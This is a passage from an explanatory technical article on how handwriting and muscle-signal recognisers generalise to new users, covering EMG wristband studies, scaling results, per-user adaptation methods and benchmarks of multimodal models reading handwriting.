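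The network receives only the muscle activity behind the pen strokes, so users can differ in ways that wouldn't show in an image or in the strokes themselves. Two people who write identical sevens may have different muscles and wrists. Even one person's signals change when they take the band off and put it back on in a slightly different place.

### Recognisers trained on one person

Kaifosh and Reardon first tested how well a recogniser trained on one person works for others. They chose 100 people who had each performed nine gestures in at least five sessions. For each person, they trained a separate network on two, three or four sessions and tested it on another. The error rate was the share of prompted gestures that the network missed or got wrong.

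Training a network on more sessions from one person made it much better for that person but only slightly better for others, for whom it still performed poorly. For 98% of participants, the network trained on their own data outperformed the other 99.

A development team therefore can't build a recogniser for the public by recording its own members for longer. It also can't search for one person whose signals suit everybody, because no network trained on one person's signals did well on other people in general.

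Another shortcut would be to sort people into a few types and train a recogniser for each. If such types existed, networks would work well for people of the same type and badly for the rest. A two-dimensional map of how well each network worked for each person showed no such groups. This evidence is weaker, because such a map can hide groups, and a type that includes one person in fifty would have only about two members among 100 people.

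The experiment doesn't rule out a single recogniser for everyone. A network trained on one person can use any pattern in that person's signals, including patterns that nobody else shares. When a network is trained on many people, such a pattern helps with only one of them, so training favours patterns that many people share.

### From 25 people to 6,527

For handwriting, each participant supplied about 75 minutes of recordings on average. Kaifosh and Reardon set aside 50 people for choosing the network's settings and 50 for testing, which left 6,527 for training. They trained networks on nine groups, from 25 people up to all 6,527, and tested each network on the same 50 new people. A simple formula fits the resulting character error rates, in percent:

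$$\text{error} = 2.1 + 26.1\,N^{-0.36} + 3.6\,D^{-4.04}.$$

$N$ is the number of training participants in hundreds, and $D$ is the number of adjustable values in the network in millions. The part with $D$ adds 3.6 points for the smallest network, with 1 million values, and practically nothing for the largest, with 60.2 million. For the largest network, the formula gives these error rates:

| Training participants | Constant part | Part that depends on participants | Predicted error |
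|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.1% | 43.0% | 45.1% |
| 400 | 2.1% | 15.8% | 17.9% |
| 6,527 | 2.1% | 5.8% | 7.9% |

Each row has about 16 times as many people as the one above it. The first step removes 27 points of error and the second removes 10. The reductions shrink because, under the power law, each doubling of $N$ multiplies the middle part by $2^{-0.36} = 0.78$, which removes about 22% of a smaller amount each time. Going from 25 people to 50 lowers the error by 9.5 points and takes about 30 more hours of recordings. Going from 6,527 to 13,054 would lower it by 1.3 points and take about 8,000 more hours. If the formula still held at that scale, an error rate of 5% would require about 45,000 people.

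Rare traits probably explain some of this pattern. Suppose one person in 1,000 moves or is built in a way that the recogniser has to learn separately. A random group of 25 has a 2.5% chance of including such a person, a group of 400 has a 33% chance, and a group of 6,527 almost certainly includes several. Training on the largest group therefore still helps, but each additional trait it covers matters to few users.

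The constant, 2.1%, is the error that would remain with unlimited people and an unlimited network. Mistakes by the participants may account for it. Some of them wrote on a touch-sensitive surface, and a visual check of those recordings suggested that they had written about 98% of the prompted characters successfully, so even a perfect recogniser would appear to be wrong about 2% of the time. The match could be a coincidence, because even the best network's error was nearly four times the constant, which means the constant can't be estimated precisely.

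A low constant would also mean that people's signals rarely conflict the way a flagged 1 conflicts with a plain 7. Most differences between people seem to be unfamiliar patterns that a network can learn from enough examples.

The curve doesn't separate the effect of more people from the effect of more data, because each new participant also added 75 minutes of recordings. The results from the single-person networks suggest that the number of people matters more, as Yuan and colleagues found with handwritten digits. But a direct test would have to increase the number of people while keeping the total hours of recordings fixed.

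Adding training participants helps some tasks more than others. For the nine gestures, the error fell almost as fast as for handwriting, with an exponent of 0.34. For a network that estimated how fast the wrist was bending, the exponent was only 0.04, and the predicted error fell from 11.0 degrees per second with 20 training participants to 10.2 with 130.

All these figures come from tests on 50 people who weren't in the training set but came from the same user population. Everyone saw a demonstration of correct and incorrect movements, and a supervisor watched the session. The researchers didn't compare results by gender, age or wrist size. They say it is unclear how well networks trained on able-bodied people would work for patients with reduced movement.

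### What people learned in the live test

In the closed-loop test, 20 people who were new to the handwriting recogniser wrote five-word phrases and watched the text appear on a screen. They could delete mistakes with a key and write the characters again. Each person completed a practice block of ten phrases and then two more blocks of ten.

Everybody finished every phrase. The median speed was 16.8 words per minute in the slowest block and 20.9 in the fastest. Kaifosh and Reardon report the faster speed as their main result. When 75 other people wrote similar phrases with a finger on a surface, with no recogniser to wait for, they reached 25.1 words per minute. People typing on phones reach about 36.

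The median error rate in the submitted text was between 3.9% and 6.6%, depending on the block. These rates are lower than the 7.9% from the formula, but that doesn't mean live use made the network more accurate. People had already corrected some of its mistakes, and a median over phrases gives little weight to the ones that went badly.

About 80% of the participants needed coaching at the start because they wrote each character slowly and deliberately, and the recogniser didn't always respond. The supervisor told them to write faster and more smoothly, as if they had a pen. Gates's team had made its recogniser look better by writing carefully, but here careful writing made recognition worse. The training recordings probably contained little slow, deliberate writing, much as the training data for 1990s speech recognisers contained little exaggerated speech.

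The network stayed the same throughout the session, so any improvement between blocks came from the participants. They wrote faster and made fewer errors after the practice block. Some of this was probably because they adapted to the machine, as the pen users did in the 1992 experiments, but some may have been because they became familiar with the test. In the gesture test, a separate group played the same game with a game controller and also did best in the final block, although they had no muscle signal to learn to produce.

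The difference of 4.1 words per minute between the slowest and fastest blocks also excludes anything people learned during the practice block, when they received most of the coaching. The researchers could have measured the effect of coaching by giving half the participants no advice and comparing the two groups' first ten phrases. If coaching accounted for most of the improvement, a short tutorial might help customers as much, but if people mainly needed time to experiment, many customers would still find the first few minutes frustrating.

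Open-loop recordings, made with the screen off before and after practice, would have separated changes in people's writing from their corrections. Each person would have written the same phrases both times, and the researchers would have run both recordings through the same network, so any fall in the error rate would have come from a change in how the person wrote.

### Twenty minutes of personal data

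The other way to reduce a user's errors is to adapt the recogniser to that user. Kaifosh and Reardon tested this on 40 of the people they had kept out of training. They continued training the network on up to 20 minutes of each person's writing, then tested it on that person's other sessions. With a network first trained on 6,400 people, 20 minutes of personal data reduced the median error rate by 16%. This test used recordings, so the result doesn't mean the 20 people in the live test would have written 16% faster.

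A 16% reduction would lower a 7.9% error rate to about 6.6%. The formula predicts the same error rate for a training group twice as large. For one user, 20 minutes of personal data therefore reduces errors about as much as 8,000 hours of recordings from strangers, although those recordings would also help every other user.

Personal data help even more when the original group is small. For a network trained on 25 people, 20 minutes of data from the user helped as much as 14,000 extra minutes from other people, about seven times the original training data. According to the formula, that much extra data would reduce the error from 45% to about 22%.

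The typical person gained less than 16%. With the network trained on all 6,527 people, the median reduction per person was about 8%, and 12% of participants got no benefit or did worse. The people with the highest error rates tended to gain the most, as in the work on impaired speech. Adaptation can therefore help users for whom the general network works poorly, if they persist long enough to supply the samples.

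Adapting the network to one person also usually makes it worse for others. When the researchers adapted it to one participant and tested it on another, performance improved in only 7% of pairs, and the error typically rose by about 9%. Two people who share a wristband would need separately adapted copies of the recogniser.

### Typing recordings from 108 people

Another Meta dataset shows how hard it is to make a recogniser work for new users when it is trained on fewer people. For *emg2qwerty*, Sivakumar, Seely and colleagues (2024) recorded 108 people typing on an ordinary keyboard with a band on each wrist. The recogniser had to identify the keys from the muscle signals alone. All participants could type without looking and, by their own account, used the standard finger for each key about 90% of the time. The recordings total 346 hours and contain over five million keystrokes.

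The researchers trained a network on 100 of these people and tested it on the other eight. With help from a language model, its character error rate was 51.8%. After further training on each new user's typing, the error rate fell to 7.0%. Sivakumar and colleagues consider a rate of about 10% or less usable in practice, so the network became usable only after this further training.

The other 100 people's data still helped. A network trained only on the new user's typing had a 9.6% error, compared with 7.0% for one that started from the general network. The general network had apparently learned something about typing that applied to new users, but not enough to identify their keystrokes without further training.

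The high error for new users can't be due only to the small number of people in the training set, which is the explanation Sivakumar and colleagues give. For 100 people, the handwriting formula predicts an error of 28% without a language model, while the typing network's error without one was 55.4%. Typing is probably harder to recognise from muscle signals than handwriting, because one finger presses several keys with similar movements. Typists also differ in which finger they use for some keys.

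### Reducing the error without more people

In *SplashNet*, Hadidi, Chan and colleagues (2025) cut the error for new typists from 51.8% to 35.7% using the same recordings. They noticed that, without the language model, the original network had an error of 22.5% on the people it had trained on and 55.4% on new people. The original researchers had also chosen between versions of the network by testing them on people it had trained on, which favours versions that have learned those people's peculiarities. Hadidi and colleagues instead chose using recordings from four people the network hadn't trained on.

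They then changed the network in several steps. The table shows the error with the language model as each change joins the earlier ones.

| Change | New users | After training on the user |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 51.8% | 7.0% |
| Fewer, broader frequency bands | 47.2% | 6.9% |
| Running normalisation | 39.2% | 6.6% |
| Hiding more of the input during training | 36.4% | 6.5% |
| Processing each hand separately with the same network | 36.4% | 5.9% |
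| Larger network | 35.7% | 5.5% |

Running normalisation made the largest difference. The strength of muscle signals can vary tenfold between people or sessions. For each measurement $x_t$, the program therefore calculates the mean $\mu_t$ and standard deviation $\sigma_t$ of that measurement so far in the session, and gives the network

$$\hat{x}_t = \frac{x_t-\mu_t}{\sigma_t}.$$

Suppose one person's reading averages 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and another's averages 3 with a standard deviation of 1. A reading of 3 is unusually high for the first person and ordinary for the second. Normalisation converts that reading to 2 for the first person and 0 for the second, so the network can distinguish the two cases.

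Running normalisation uses samples from the new user but needs no labels, so the user doesn't have to type a set text first. It reduced error by 8 points here, presumably because differences in signal strength are large and easy to correct. By contrast, the more general method of this kind by Blanchard and his colleagues barely helped on blood samples.

During training, the program blanked out more than half of the measurements on average, so the network couldn't depend on complicated combinations that only a few people produce. This helped new users, but without running normalisation it made the network slightly worse for users it had been adapted to. A known user's complicated patterns are useful information, so discarding them can make the network less accurate for that user.

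If typing errors fell with the number of people as handwriting errors do, these changes would reduce errors as much as nearly tripling the training group. All eight test users benefited, and two reached error rates between 20% and 30%. But the average is still far above 10%, and its standard error is about 2.4 points because there were only eight people. The gains for known users depend on the language model. Without it, the final network's error after personal training was 12.4%, compared with 11.3% for the original.

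A study of 30 people from the same dataset helps show which parts of the signal carry over to new users. In *From Muscle to Text with MyoText*, Roy Chowdhury, Sen and Ding (2026) trained one network to identify the typed letter and another to identify only the finger that typed it. In ordinary cross-validation, the networks correctly identified 51.2% of letters and 85.5% of fingers. On five people left out of training, accuracy fell to 28.5% for letters but only to 81.4% for fingers.

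People therefore seem to use similar muscle patterns to move a given finger, but differ more in how they reach for a particular key. But identifying the finger doesn't identify the letter, because in standard touch typing the left index finger types six letters. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues use a dictionary and a language model to choose between the possible words. This works less well for passwords and names, which a dictionary may not contain.

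### Personal data in live use

These typing results all come from recordings, and an October 2026 experiment suggests that the benefit of personal data can disappear in live use. In *Is User Calibration Still Necessary for Continuous Myoelectric Control?* (Hariri, Englehart and Scheme, 2026), 16 people steered a cursor by opening or closing a hand or bending a wrist, while an armband with eight sensors read their muscle signals. Each person used nine recognisers in random order, without knowing which was which. Six had trained only on 306 other people, and three had trained on samples from the participant, with or without the other people's data.

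On recordings, the best general recogniser was right 73.1% of the time and the best personal one 90.6%. In live use, participants reached 71.0% of the targets in time with that general recogniser and 67.2% with the personal one, but chance could easily explain this difference. The general recognisers produced more direct and steadier cursor movements. When participants succeeded, they moved the cursor somewhat faster with the personal recognisers, partly because their speed settings were based on the participant's own muscle strength.

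A network adapted to a few prompted, steady contractions may fit those well but handle the changes between movements badly. Its advantage would then look larger on the recordings than it is, because they contain the same kind of contraction. Participants could also correct the cursor's course as it moved.

The result is less clear for people with no practice. Ten of the 16 participants had some experience of muscle control, and everyone practised with a general recogniser for up to five minutes before the test. That practice may have favoured the general recognisers. The experiment could also have missed a moderate benefit from personal data, because it had so few participants and their completion rates varied widely.

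The experiment used five simple commands, so it doesn't show whether personal data would help someone write. To find out, Kaifosh and Reardon could have had new users try both the general handwriting network and a copy adapted to them, in random order, and compared the users' writing speed and remaining errors with each.

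## Handwriting readers today: unfamiliar documents, general models and adaptation to one writer

Handwriting researchers have an advantage over makers of wristbands because libraries and laboratories have already collected and labelled a great deal of writing. They can train a recogniser on one collection and test it on another. Garrido-Munoz and Calvo-Zaragoza trained each of eight recognisers separately on each of seven collections and tested it on the other six, for a total of 336 tests (8 × 7 × 6).

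The recognisers had average character error rates of 5% to 10% on new lines from the collection they had trained on, and 37% to 54% on other collections. Even the higher figures are optimistic, because they include only the result from the best training collection for each test collection. Someone with unread documents wouldn't know in advance which training collection would work best.

### More than a change of writer

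Two of the collections contain recent handwriting: IAM, in English, by 657 writers, and Rimes, in French, by about 1,300. Four others each contain one writer's handwriting, including English manuscripts from the Bentham papers and a Spanish manuscript from 1545 known as Rodrigo. The seventh contains German documents from the fifteenth to the nineteenth century. The table gives character error rates for CRNN, one of the two designs that performed best on unfamiliar collections.

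| Trained on | IAM (English) | Rimes (French) | Bentham (English) | Rodrigo (Spanish) | German documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAM | 6.4% | 25.0% | 25.3% | 40.9% | 86.2% |
| Rimes | 35.4% | 3.7% | 50.2% | 47.1% | 87.9% |
| Bentham | 34.9% | 45.3% | 4.7% | 43.8% | 78.7% |
| Rodrigo | 65.7% | 61.4% | 66.3% | 1.7% | 85.3% |

The low figures for Bentham and Rodrigo come from recognisers tested on a writer they were trained on, so they don't measure performance on new users. The other figures combine a change of writer with changes of language, period and script. On IAM's modern English, a recogniser trained on 1,300 French writers did no better than one trained on the single hand in the Bentham collection. Training on many writers, which helped so much with digits and muscle signals, did not make up for the wrong language.

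Language matters because a recogniser also learns which letters tend to follow each other. After training on English it expects an h after a t, which helps with a smudged "the" but not with French. To compare the text of two collections, Garrido-Munoz and Calvo-Zaragoza counted sequences of one to five characters. If sequence $j$ has frequency $P_j$ in the training text and $Q_j$ in the test text, the divergence for sequences of a given length is

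$$\sum_j P_j \log\frac{P_j}{Q_j},$$

which is zero when all the frequencies match. They then ran a factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying quantities behind many measurements. The quantity most closely tied to this divergence had a correlation of 0.62 with the error on unfamiliar collections, the strongest of the four they found.

Differences in appearance seemed to matter less, but the evidence for this is weak. The researchers trained a network to reproduce the images of one collection and measured how badly it reproduced those of another. This measure probably reflects ink and paper as much as letter shapes. Its correlation with the recognisers' error was −0.3, which, taken at face value, means that recognisers did slightly better on collections that looked less familiar. The researchers instead interpret it as a modest harm from visual difference.

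An experiment with artificial handwriting gives more direct evidence about language. The researchers produced lines of text in five languages using 4,000 handwriting-style fonts, then trained the recognisers on these lines instead of real ones. Error on the real collections fell by about 6 points on average, even when the artificial text was in a different language from the test collection. When the languages matched, the improvement reached more than 11 points. Since the fonts were the same, the extra gain came from the text. But most of the gap between familiar and unfamiliar collections remained, so language can't be the whole explanation.

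Measuring the effect of a new writer alone requires keeping the other conditions roughly the same. Peer, Scius-Bertrand and colleagues (2026) came close to this in *BullingerDB*, using the letters of Heinrich Bullinger, a sixteenth-century Swiss church reformer, and his correspondents. They trained recognisers on letters by 144 people who had each written at least 50, then tested them on other letters by the same people and on letters by 652 people who were not in the training data. The best recogniser's character error rate was 8.2% for the known writers and 9.6% for the new ones.

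A new writer therefore added 1.4 points, compared with 30 points or more for a new collection. The recogniser had been trained on nearly 400,000 lines from the same correspondence, so its training already covered the languages, abbreviations and general style of the period. The figures are approximate because the reference transcriptions also came from a recogniser and had an error rate of 6.5% on 50 pages transcribed by hand. Three of the new writers had error rates of 50% or more, but three among 652 are too few to affect the average much.

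### Models trained on almost everything

A historian with unfamiliar documents can now ask a multimodal model to transcribe a page without first choosing a training collection. Such models train on text and images from a huge range of sources. The ones that Garrido-Munoz and Calvo-Zaragoza tried read handwriting poorly, but more recent ones are much better.

*WILDHANDBENCH* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 500 difficult handwritten documents, two thirds of them in simplified Chinese and most of the rest in English. They included letters, medical records, school notes and calligraphy. People also read the same images once, without looking anything up. In the table, higher scores are better, and the text score is 100 minus the percentage of characters that would need editing. PaddleOCR-VL-1.6 was the best of the models built specifically to read documents.

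| | Text | Tables | Formulas | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 69.9 | 74.8 | 86.6 | 77.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 75.7 | 60.4 | 79.4 | 71.9 |
| PaddleOCR-VL-1.6 | 58.5 | 52.4 | 51.8 | 54.2 |

People did best overall, but Gemini 3.1 Pro did better on ordinary text. The overall score weights text, tables and formulas equally, although 73% of the documents were ordinary text. If each kind counted in proportion to its number of documents, Gemini would score 73.6 and people 72.4. The comparison may also favour the models slightly, because the annotators who prepared the correct answers could consult transcriptions from three multimodal models. All the human readers were native Chinese speakers, who may have found cursive English harder to read than native English speakers would.

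The six highest-scoring models were all general ones. The specialised models had done well on printed documents, where some score above 90. This is another case of systems that work on familiar material and fail elsewhere. The test doesn't show that a general model would beat a recogniser trained on the handwriting in question. It also covers only models available by July 2026, and newer ones may score higher.

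Some older results allow a rough comparison between general models and recognisers trained for handwriting. Guo, Zhang and Jiang (2026) tested 13 systems on 77,572 images in *OmniHandwritingOCR*. Nearly all their English images were lines from IAM, and Qwen2.5-VL-72B had the lowest character error rate on English, at 16.0%. They had used this model to discard lines that were too easy, but kept about 85% of IAM. If the model made no errors on the discarded lines, its rate on all of IAM would be about 14%. In Garrido-Munoz and Calvo-Zaragoza's tests, the best recogniser trained on IAM had an error rate of 5.8%, and the best one trained on another collection had 28.6%.

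Broad training therefore seems to prevent much of the loss of accuracy on unfamiliar writing, but a recogniser trained on the relevant collection is still better. The comparison may overstate the general model's accuracy, because IAM has been public for years and the model's training data may have included its lines. Guo and colleagues acknowledge this problem and added images from thousands of newly collected student answer sheets partly to avoid it.

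A broadly trained model can still be much better at some languages or tasks than others. In the same tests, Kimi-VL-A3B had the lowest error rate on single-line formulas, 10.9%, but 38.0% on English text. GPT-4o had 20.1% on English and 43.9% on Chinese. *METATR* (2026), a benchmark of documents in many languages, reports similar contrasts between newer models. Claude Opus 4.5 had a character error rate of 16.9% on Arabic and 31.4% on Bulgarian, while GPT-5.1 had 62.2% and 37.0%. Gemini 3 Pro did better than either, with 13.8% and 4.6%. A buyer who knows only a model's average score could choose badly for a particular language.

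### Errors that read well

Zhang and colleagues also studied what kind of mistakes the models made. They lined up each transcription with the correct text and picked out the segments that differed. A separate language model then scored how probable each version was as text, without access to the image. If the wrong version scored higher than the right one, they counted the error as prior-driven, meaning that the handwriting model had apparently relied on language patterns rather than on the ink. They always counted added text that had no counterpart on the page as prior-driven.

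Suppose a note says "Meet Jonn at the quay" and the transcription says "Meet John at the guay today". "John" is more probable than "Jonn", so its four characters count as prior-driven. "Guay" is less probable than "quay", so this looks like a purely visual mistake. "Today" is an addition of five characters. The prior-driven share of the error is then

$$\frac{4+5}{4+4+5} = 69\%.$$

This share ranged from 63% to 91% across the 18 models, compared with 49% for people. But the average combines very different results for the three kinds of document.

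| Prior-driven share of errors | Text | Tables | Formulas | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 67% | 34% | 46% | 49% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71% | 67% | 95% | 78% |
| PaddleOCR-VL-1.6 | 53% | 53% | 88% | 64% |

On ordinary text, people and Gemini had similar shares of prior-driven errors, and eight of the 18 models had a lower share than people. Most of the overall difference comes from tables and formulas. The formula results are doubtful because models write formulas in LaTeX, a markup language, and language models assign high probability to its standard phrases. Zhang and colleagues point out that even a harmless difference in notation can therefore count as a prior-driven error.

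The measure also gives the share of errors that are prior-driven, not their number. A strong model may have a high share because it makes few visual mistakes. On text, Gemini's error rate was 24% and people's was 30%, so prior-driven errors affected very roughly 17 characters in 100 for Gemini and 20 for people.

The examples are more worrying than these averages. One medical record gave a diagnosis of acute mesenteric lymphadenitis, acute enteritis and terminal ileitis. Gemini transcribed the first two as diverticulitis and polyps of the colon, and got the third right. Where the doctor had written to continue oral medication, Gemini named two drugs and gave a dose for one. The human reader couldn't make out most of the diagnosis either, but replaced the illegible characters with question marks.

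Readers can see that they need to check the original when a transcription contains a question mark or a garbled word such as "guay", which fails a spelling check. A wrong but plausible diagnosis looks correct, so they can find the mistake only by comparing the transcription with the image, which is the work the model was supposed to save. The Newton's first recogniser also turned illegible words into other real words, but "Egg freckles?" was absurd enough to notice.

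Models can also fail to transcribe a writer's mistakes as written. Guo and colleagues kept students' errors in the reference transcriptions for their test, and found that several models corrected the errors or added missing steps to a calculation. If a teacher used such a model to help with marking, some students would get credit for work they hadn't done, and the teacher would not see what they had misunderstood.

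Such errors could be especially common for people with unusual handwriting. Like the speech recognisers that turned "Humboldt" into "humble", a handwriting reader relies more on its expectations when the signal is weak. The errors would be most common in names, rare words and dialect, where expectations are least reliable. *WildHandBench* and *OmniHandwritingOCR* don't report error by writer, so their results can't show whether this happens. Peer and colleagues do report error by writer, but only for specialised recognisers. A general model could have a low average error and still fail for some people as badly as those recognisers failed for three of Bullinger's correspondents.

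### Retraining the last layer

When a recogniser reads one person's handwriting badly, developers can adapt it with samples from that person, as they did with the muscle-signal wristband. One method changes only the end of a neural network. The earlier layers turn an image $x$ into a list of features $h(x)$, such as how strongly it shows an angle or a crossbar. The last layer multiplies these features by weights $w_k$ to give each character $k$ a score,

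$$s_k = w_k \cdot h(x),$$

and the recogniser chooses the character with the highest score. The earlier layers have learned from many people what strokes look like, so they can stay as they are. Only the weights need to change to suit the new user, which takes far fewer samples than training a whole network.

Training on one labelled sample works in three steps. First, the program calculates the scores and converts them into probabilities, $p_k = e^{s_k}/\sum_j e^{s_j}$. Next, it compares these with the correct answer, which has a probability of 1 for the right character $y$ and 0 for every other. Finally, it changes the weights by

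$$w_k \leftarrow w_k + \eta\,(\mathbb{1}[k=y]-p_k)\,h(x),$$

where $\mathbb{1}[k=y]$ is 1 for the right character and 0 otherwise, and $\eta$ sets the size of the step.

In an invented example, a network uses two features, an angle at the top and a crossbar. Their weights are $(2,-2)$ for a 7 and $(1,1)$ for a 4. A new user writes crossed sevens with features $(1,1)$, which the network classifies as 4s. It correctly classifies her fours, which have features $(0.5,1)$. She supplies one labeled crossed seven.

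| | Her 7, scored as 7 | Her 7, scored as 4 | Her 4, scored as 7 | Her 4, scored as 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before adaptation | 0 | 2 | −1 | 1.5 |
| One step with $\eta = 1$ | 1.76 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| Two steps with $\eta = 0.5$ | 1.44 | 0.56 | 0.08 | 0.42 |

One large step corrects the seven but makes the network read her fours as sevens. Two smaller steps correct the seven without causing this error. Real networks use hundreds of features to distinguish dozens of characters, so such side effects are harder to predict. Developers can limit them by taking small steps, training on samples of every character, and testing the adapted network on samples they held back.

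Platt and Matic, in *A Constructive RBF Network for Writer Adaptation*, describe earlier recognisers that replaced the last layer in this way for each user. Their own method leaves the network unchanged and corrects its output. They had noticed that the network tended to produce the same pattern of scores each time it was given a particular odd letter shape, even when its answer was wrong. When a user first corrects such an error, a small added module stores the pattern and an adjustment that moves the scores towards the right answer.

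Suppose the network scores someone's unusual r at 0.3 as r and 0.6 as n. The module's target is 0.9 for the right character and 0.1 for the others. The first correction moves each score a quarter of the way to its target, so the same shape next scores 0.45 as r and 0.475 as n, and the network still misreads it as n. The second correction moves the scores a fifth of the remaining way, to 0.54 and 0.40, so the network reads the third r correctly. In practice, most users needed to show the module a shape only two or three times.

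Platt and Matic tested the module live with five people whose writing the network recognized poorly. Each wrote between 39 and 93 words, and the module cut their word errors by 45% on average. One person's error rate fell from 54% to 21%, and another's from 42% to 31%. These rates include words written before the module had learned anything, so later performance was better. But the participants were told to write more of their unusual characters than they normally would, which gave the module more mistakes to correct than it would have in everyday use.

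### Blending personal and general estimates

An adapted recogniser also has to decide how far to trust a few samples from one person over a large number from everyone else. A common solution is to take a weighted average of the two estimates:

$$\text{blend} = \frac{n}{n+\tau}\,(\text{personal estimate}) + \frac{\tau}{n+\tau}\,(\text{general estimate}).$$

Here $n$ is the number of personal samples and $\tau$ is the number at which both estimates count equally. With no samples, the recogniser uses only the general estimate. The estimate from the user's own writing gains weight as samples accumulate.

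This can solve the problem of the flagged 1, which looks the same as another person's plain 7. In the earlier example with population $Q'$, 40% of people wrote that shape for a 7 and 20% wrote it for a 1. The general estimate therefore gives the shape a one-third probability of meaning 1, and the recogniser reads it as 7. Suppose a writer who flags their 1s labels some samples of the shape, all as 1, and $\tau$ is 4.

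| Labelled samples | Weight on personal estimate | Blended probability of a 1 | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 33% | 7 |
| 1 | 20% | 47% | 7 |
| 2 | 33% | 56% | 1 |
| 20 | 83% | 89% | 1 |

Two samples are enough to change the reading, which no number of samples from other people could do.

With $\tau = 1$, a single sample would raise the probability to 67% and change the reading at once. But if a plain writer mislabelled one 7 as a 1, the recogniser would misread every later 7. With $\tau = 4$, the recogniser learns more slowly but can tolerate one wrong label.

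For a measurement such as the gap between letters, if the variation within one person's writing and the variation between people's averages both follow a normal distribution, the best value of $\tau$ is the first variance divided by the second. If one person's gaps have a standard deviation of 2 mm and the averages of different people have a standard deviation of 1 mm, then $\tau = 2^2/1^2 = 4$. A few personal samples help more when $\tau$ is small, so they are very informative when people are consistent but very different from each other, and add little when everyone is erratic in much the same way.

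A system can also blend whole recognisers. Szummer and Bishop, in *Discriminative Writer Adaptation*, trained several classifiers on different clusters of writers and chose a combination of them for each new user. This should need few samples, since the program only has to find the right mixture. It offers less help to someone whose letter shapes appear in none of the clusters.

### Samples in the prompt

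A newer approach leaves all the weights unchanged and gives the network some of the user's writing, with its transcription, alongside the line to be read. Simon, Nicolas and colleagues (2026) trained a network to work this way in *Few-shot Writer Adaptation via Multimodal In-Context Learning*. It has 8 million parameters, far fewer than a general multimodal model.

The network outputs numbers instead of letters, and the number for each letter depends on the handwriting sample. If the sample is the word "letter", then l is 1, e is 2, t is 3 and r is 4. To read "tree" in the same handwriting, the network has to output 3, 4, 2, 2. Because the numbers change with every sample, the network can't memorise which shape goes with which number and has to look for the matching shape in the sample. If it meets a b, which isn't in the sample, it gives a special output meaning "not shown".

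Simon and colleagues combined this network with an ordinary recogniser and, for each character, used the prediction with the higher confidence. The table gives error rates for new writers in IAM and Rimes.

| Error rate | Ordinary recogniser, no labelled lines | 1 line from the writer | 3 lines | 9 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAM, characters | 4.22% | 4.20% | 4.00% | 3.92% |
| IAM, words | 14.10% | 14.60% | 13.96% | 13.81% |
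| Rimes, characters | 2.91% | 2.83% | 2.47% | 2.34% |
| Rimes, words | 8.67% | 9.91% | 8.86% | 8.01% |

With nine sample lines from a writer, the combined system made 7% fewer character errors on IAM and 20% fewer on Rimes. With only one line, the character error rate hardly changed and the word error rate rose, perhaps because the combined system spread its mistakes over more words. The benefit varied between writers, and even on lines whose characters all appeared in the samples, the ordinary recogniser was better for some writers.

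Part of the improvement may come from combining two networks, which often helps even when neither uses any information about the user. The steady gain as the sample grows from one line to nine suggests that the samples matter, but longer samples also contain more of the alphabet. Giving the network nine lines from a different writer would show how much of the gain depends on the right person's handwriting.

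People can also put samples in the prompt of a general multimodal model, but these results don't show that it would help. Simon and colleagues cite research in which such models relied heavily on the text of the examples and made little use of the images. Similarly, the speech models that Moure and colleagues tested transcribed hardly any better when given a description of the speaker's diagnosis. A general model may need training on such examples before it can use them well.

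### The costs of adaptation

All these methods require an accurate record of what the user wrote. Having the user copy a set text provides correct labels but takes effort. Taking labels from everyday corrections is easier, but people overlook mistakes, especially ones that read naturally. If a model turns "prefix" into "parameter", as Gemini did with one letter in *WildHandBench*, and the user doesn't notice, the program may store the wrong word as a confirmed label and train the recogniser to repeat the mistake.

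Some methods adapt to a writer without any labels. MetaWriter does this by having a network reconstruct images of the person's handwriting. Its published character error rates, 3.32% on IAM and 2.13% on Rimes, are lower than those Simon and colleagues report for their own method, though they couldn't fully reproduce MetaWriter's results. Learning to reconstruct a flagged 1 wouldn't teach the network that it means 1, so this approach should help more with unfamiliar shapes than with ambiguous ones.

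With few samples, a network can also overfit, learning quirks of those samples that don't recur in the person's later writing. In *Cross-Domain Few-Shot Writer Adaptation for Real-World Handwritten Mathematical Expression Recognition*, Silva, Marqueses and Ilao (2026) retrained all the weights of a formula recogniser for one person at a time. For 64 people in a public collection, most of whom supplied only seven training samples, the average share of formulas the recogniser read perfectly fell slightly.

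Two people then provided more samples. With 20 samples written on a screen, the share of formulas read perfectly rose from 50.0% to 63.5% for one person and from 76.1% to 84.8% for the other. On paper, the second person's share fell from 91.3% to 89.6%. This is weak evidence of overfitting, because each test had 46 formulas and the decline amounts to one more mistake in four of five training runs. It does suggest that adaptation helps little when a recogniser already reads someone's writing well. The simplest safeguard is to keep a few of the user's samples out of training and go back to the general recogniser if the adapted one reads them worse.

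More samples didn't always help either. Accuracy on the first person's writing on a screen was 63.0% after training on five samples but 52.2% after training on eight. Silva and colleagues repeated each test with the same samples in a different order, so it is unclear how much of the drop was due to the particular formulas the person supplied.

The benefits also come late. Platt and Matic's module could not help users until they had corrected some errors, so people who leave after a bad first experience never benefit from it. Adaptation suits a personal notebook much better than a post office or a census, because one user writes in the notebook for years and has a reason to correct mistakes.

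The writers in an archive may be dead, but a scholar can label samples of their handwriting. Labelling nine lines from each of the 652 new writers in Bullinger's correspondence would mean transcribing 5,868 lines, about 8% of the lines in that part of the collection. If this removed 7% to 20% of the character errors, as in the tests by Simon and colleagues, the average error rate on the remaining lines would fall from 9.6% to between 7.7% and 8.9%. Starting with the three writers whose error rates were 50% or more would probably be more useful, but the scholar would first have to check some transcriptions for every writer to identify them.
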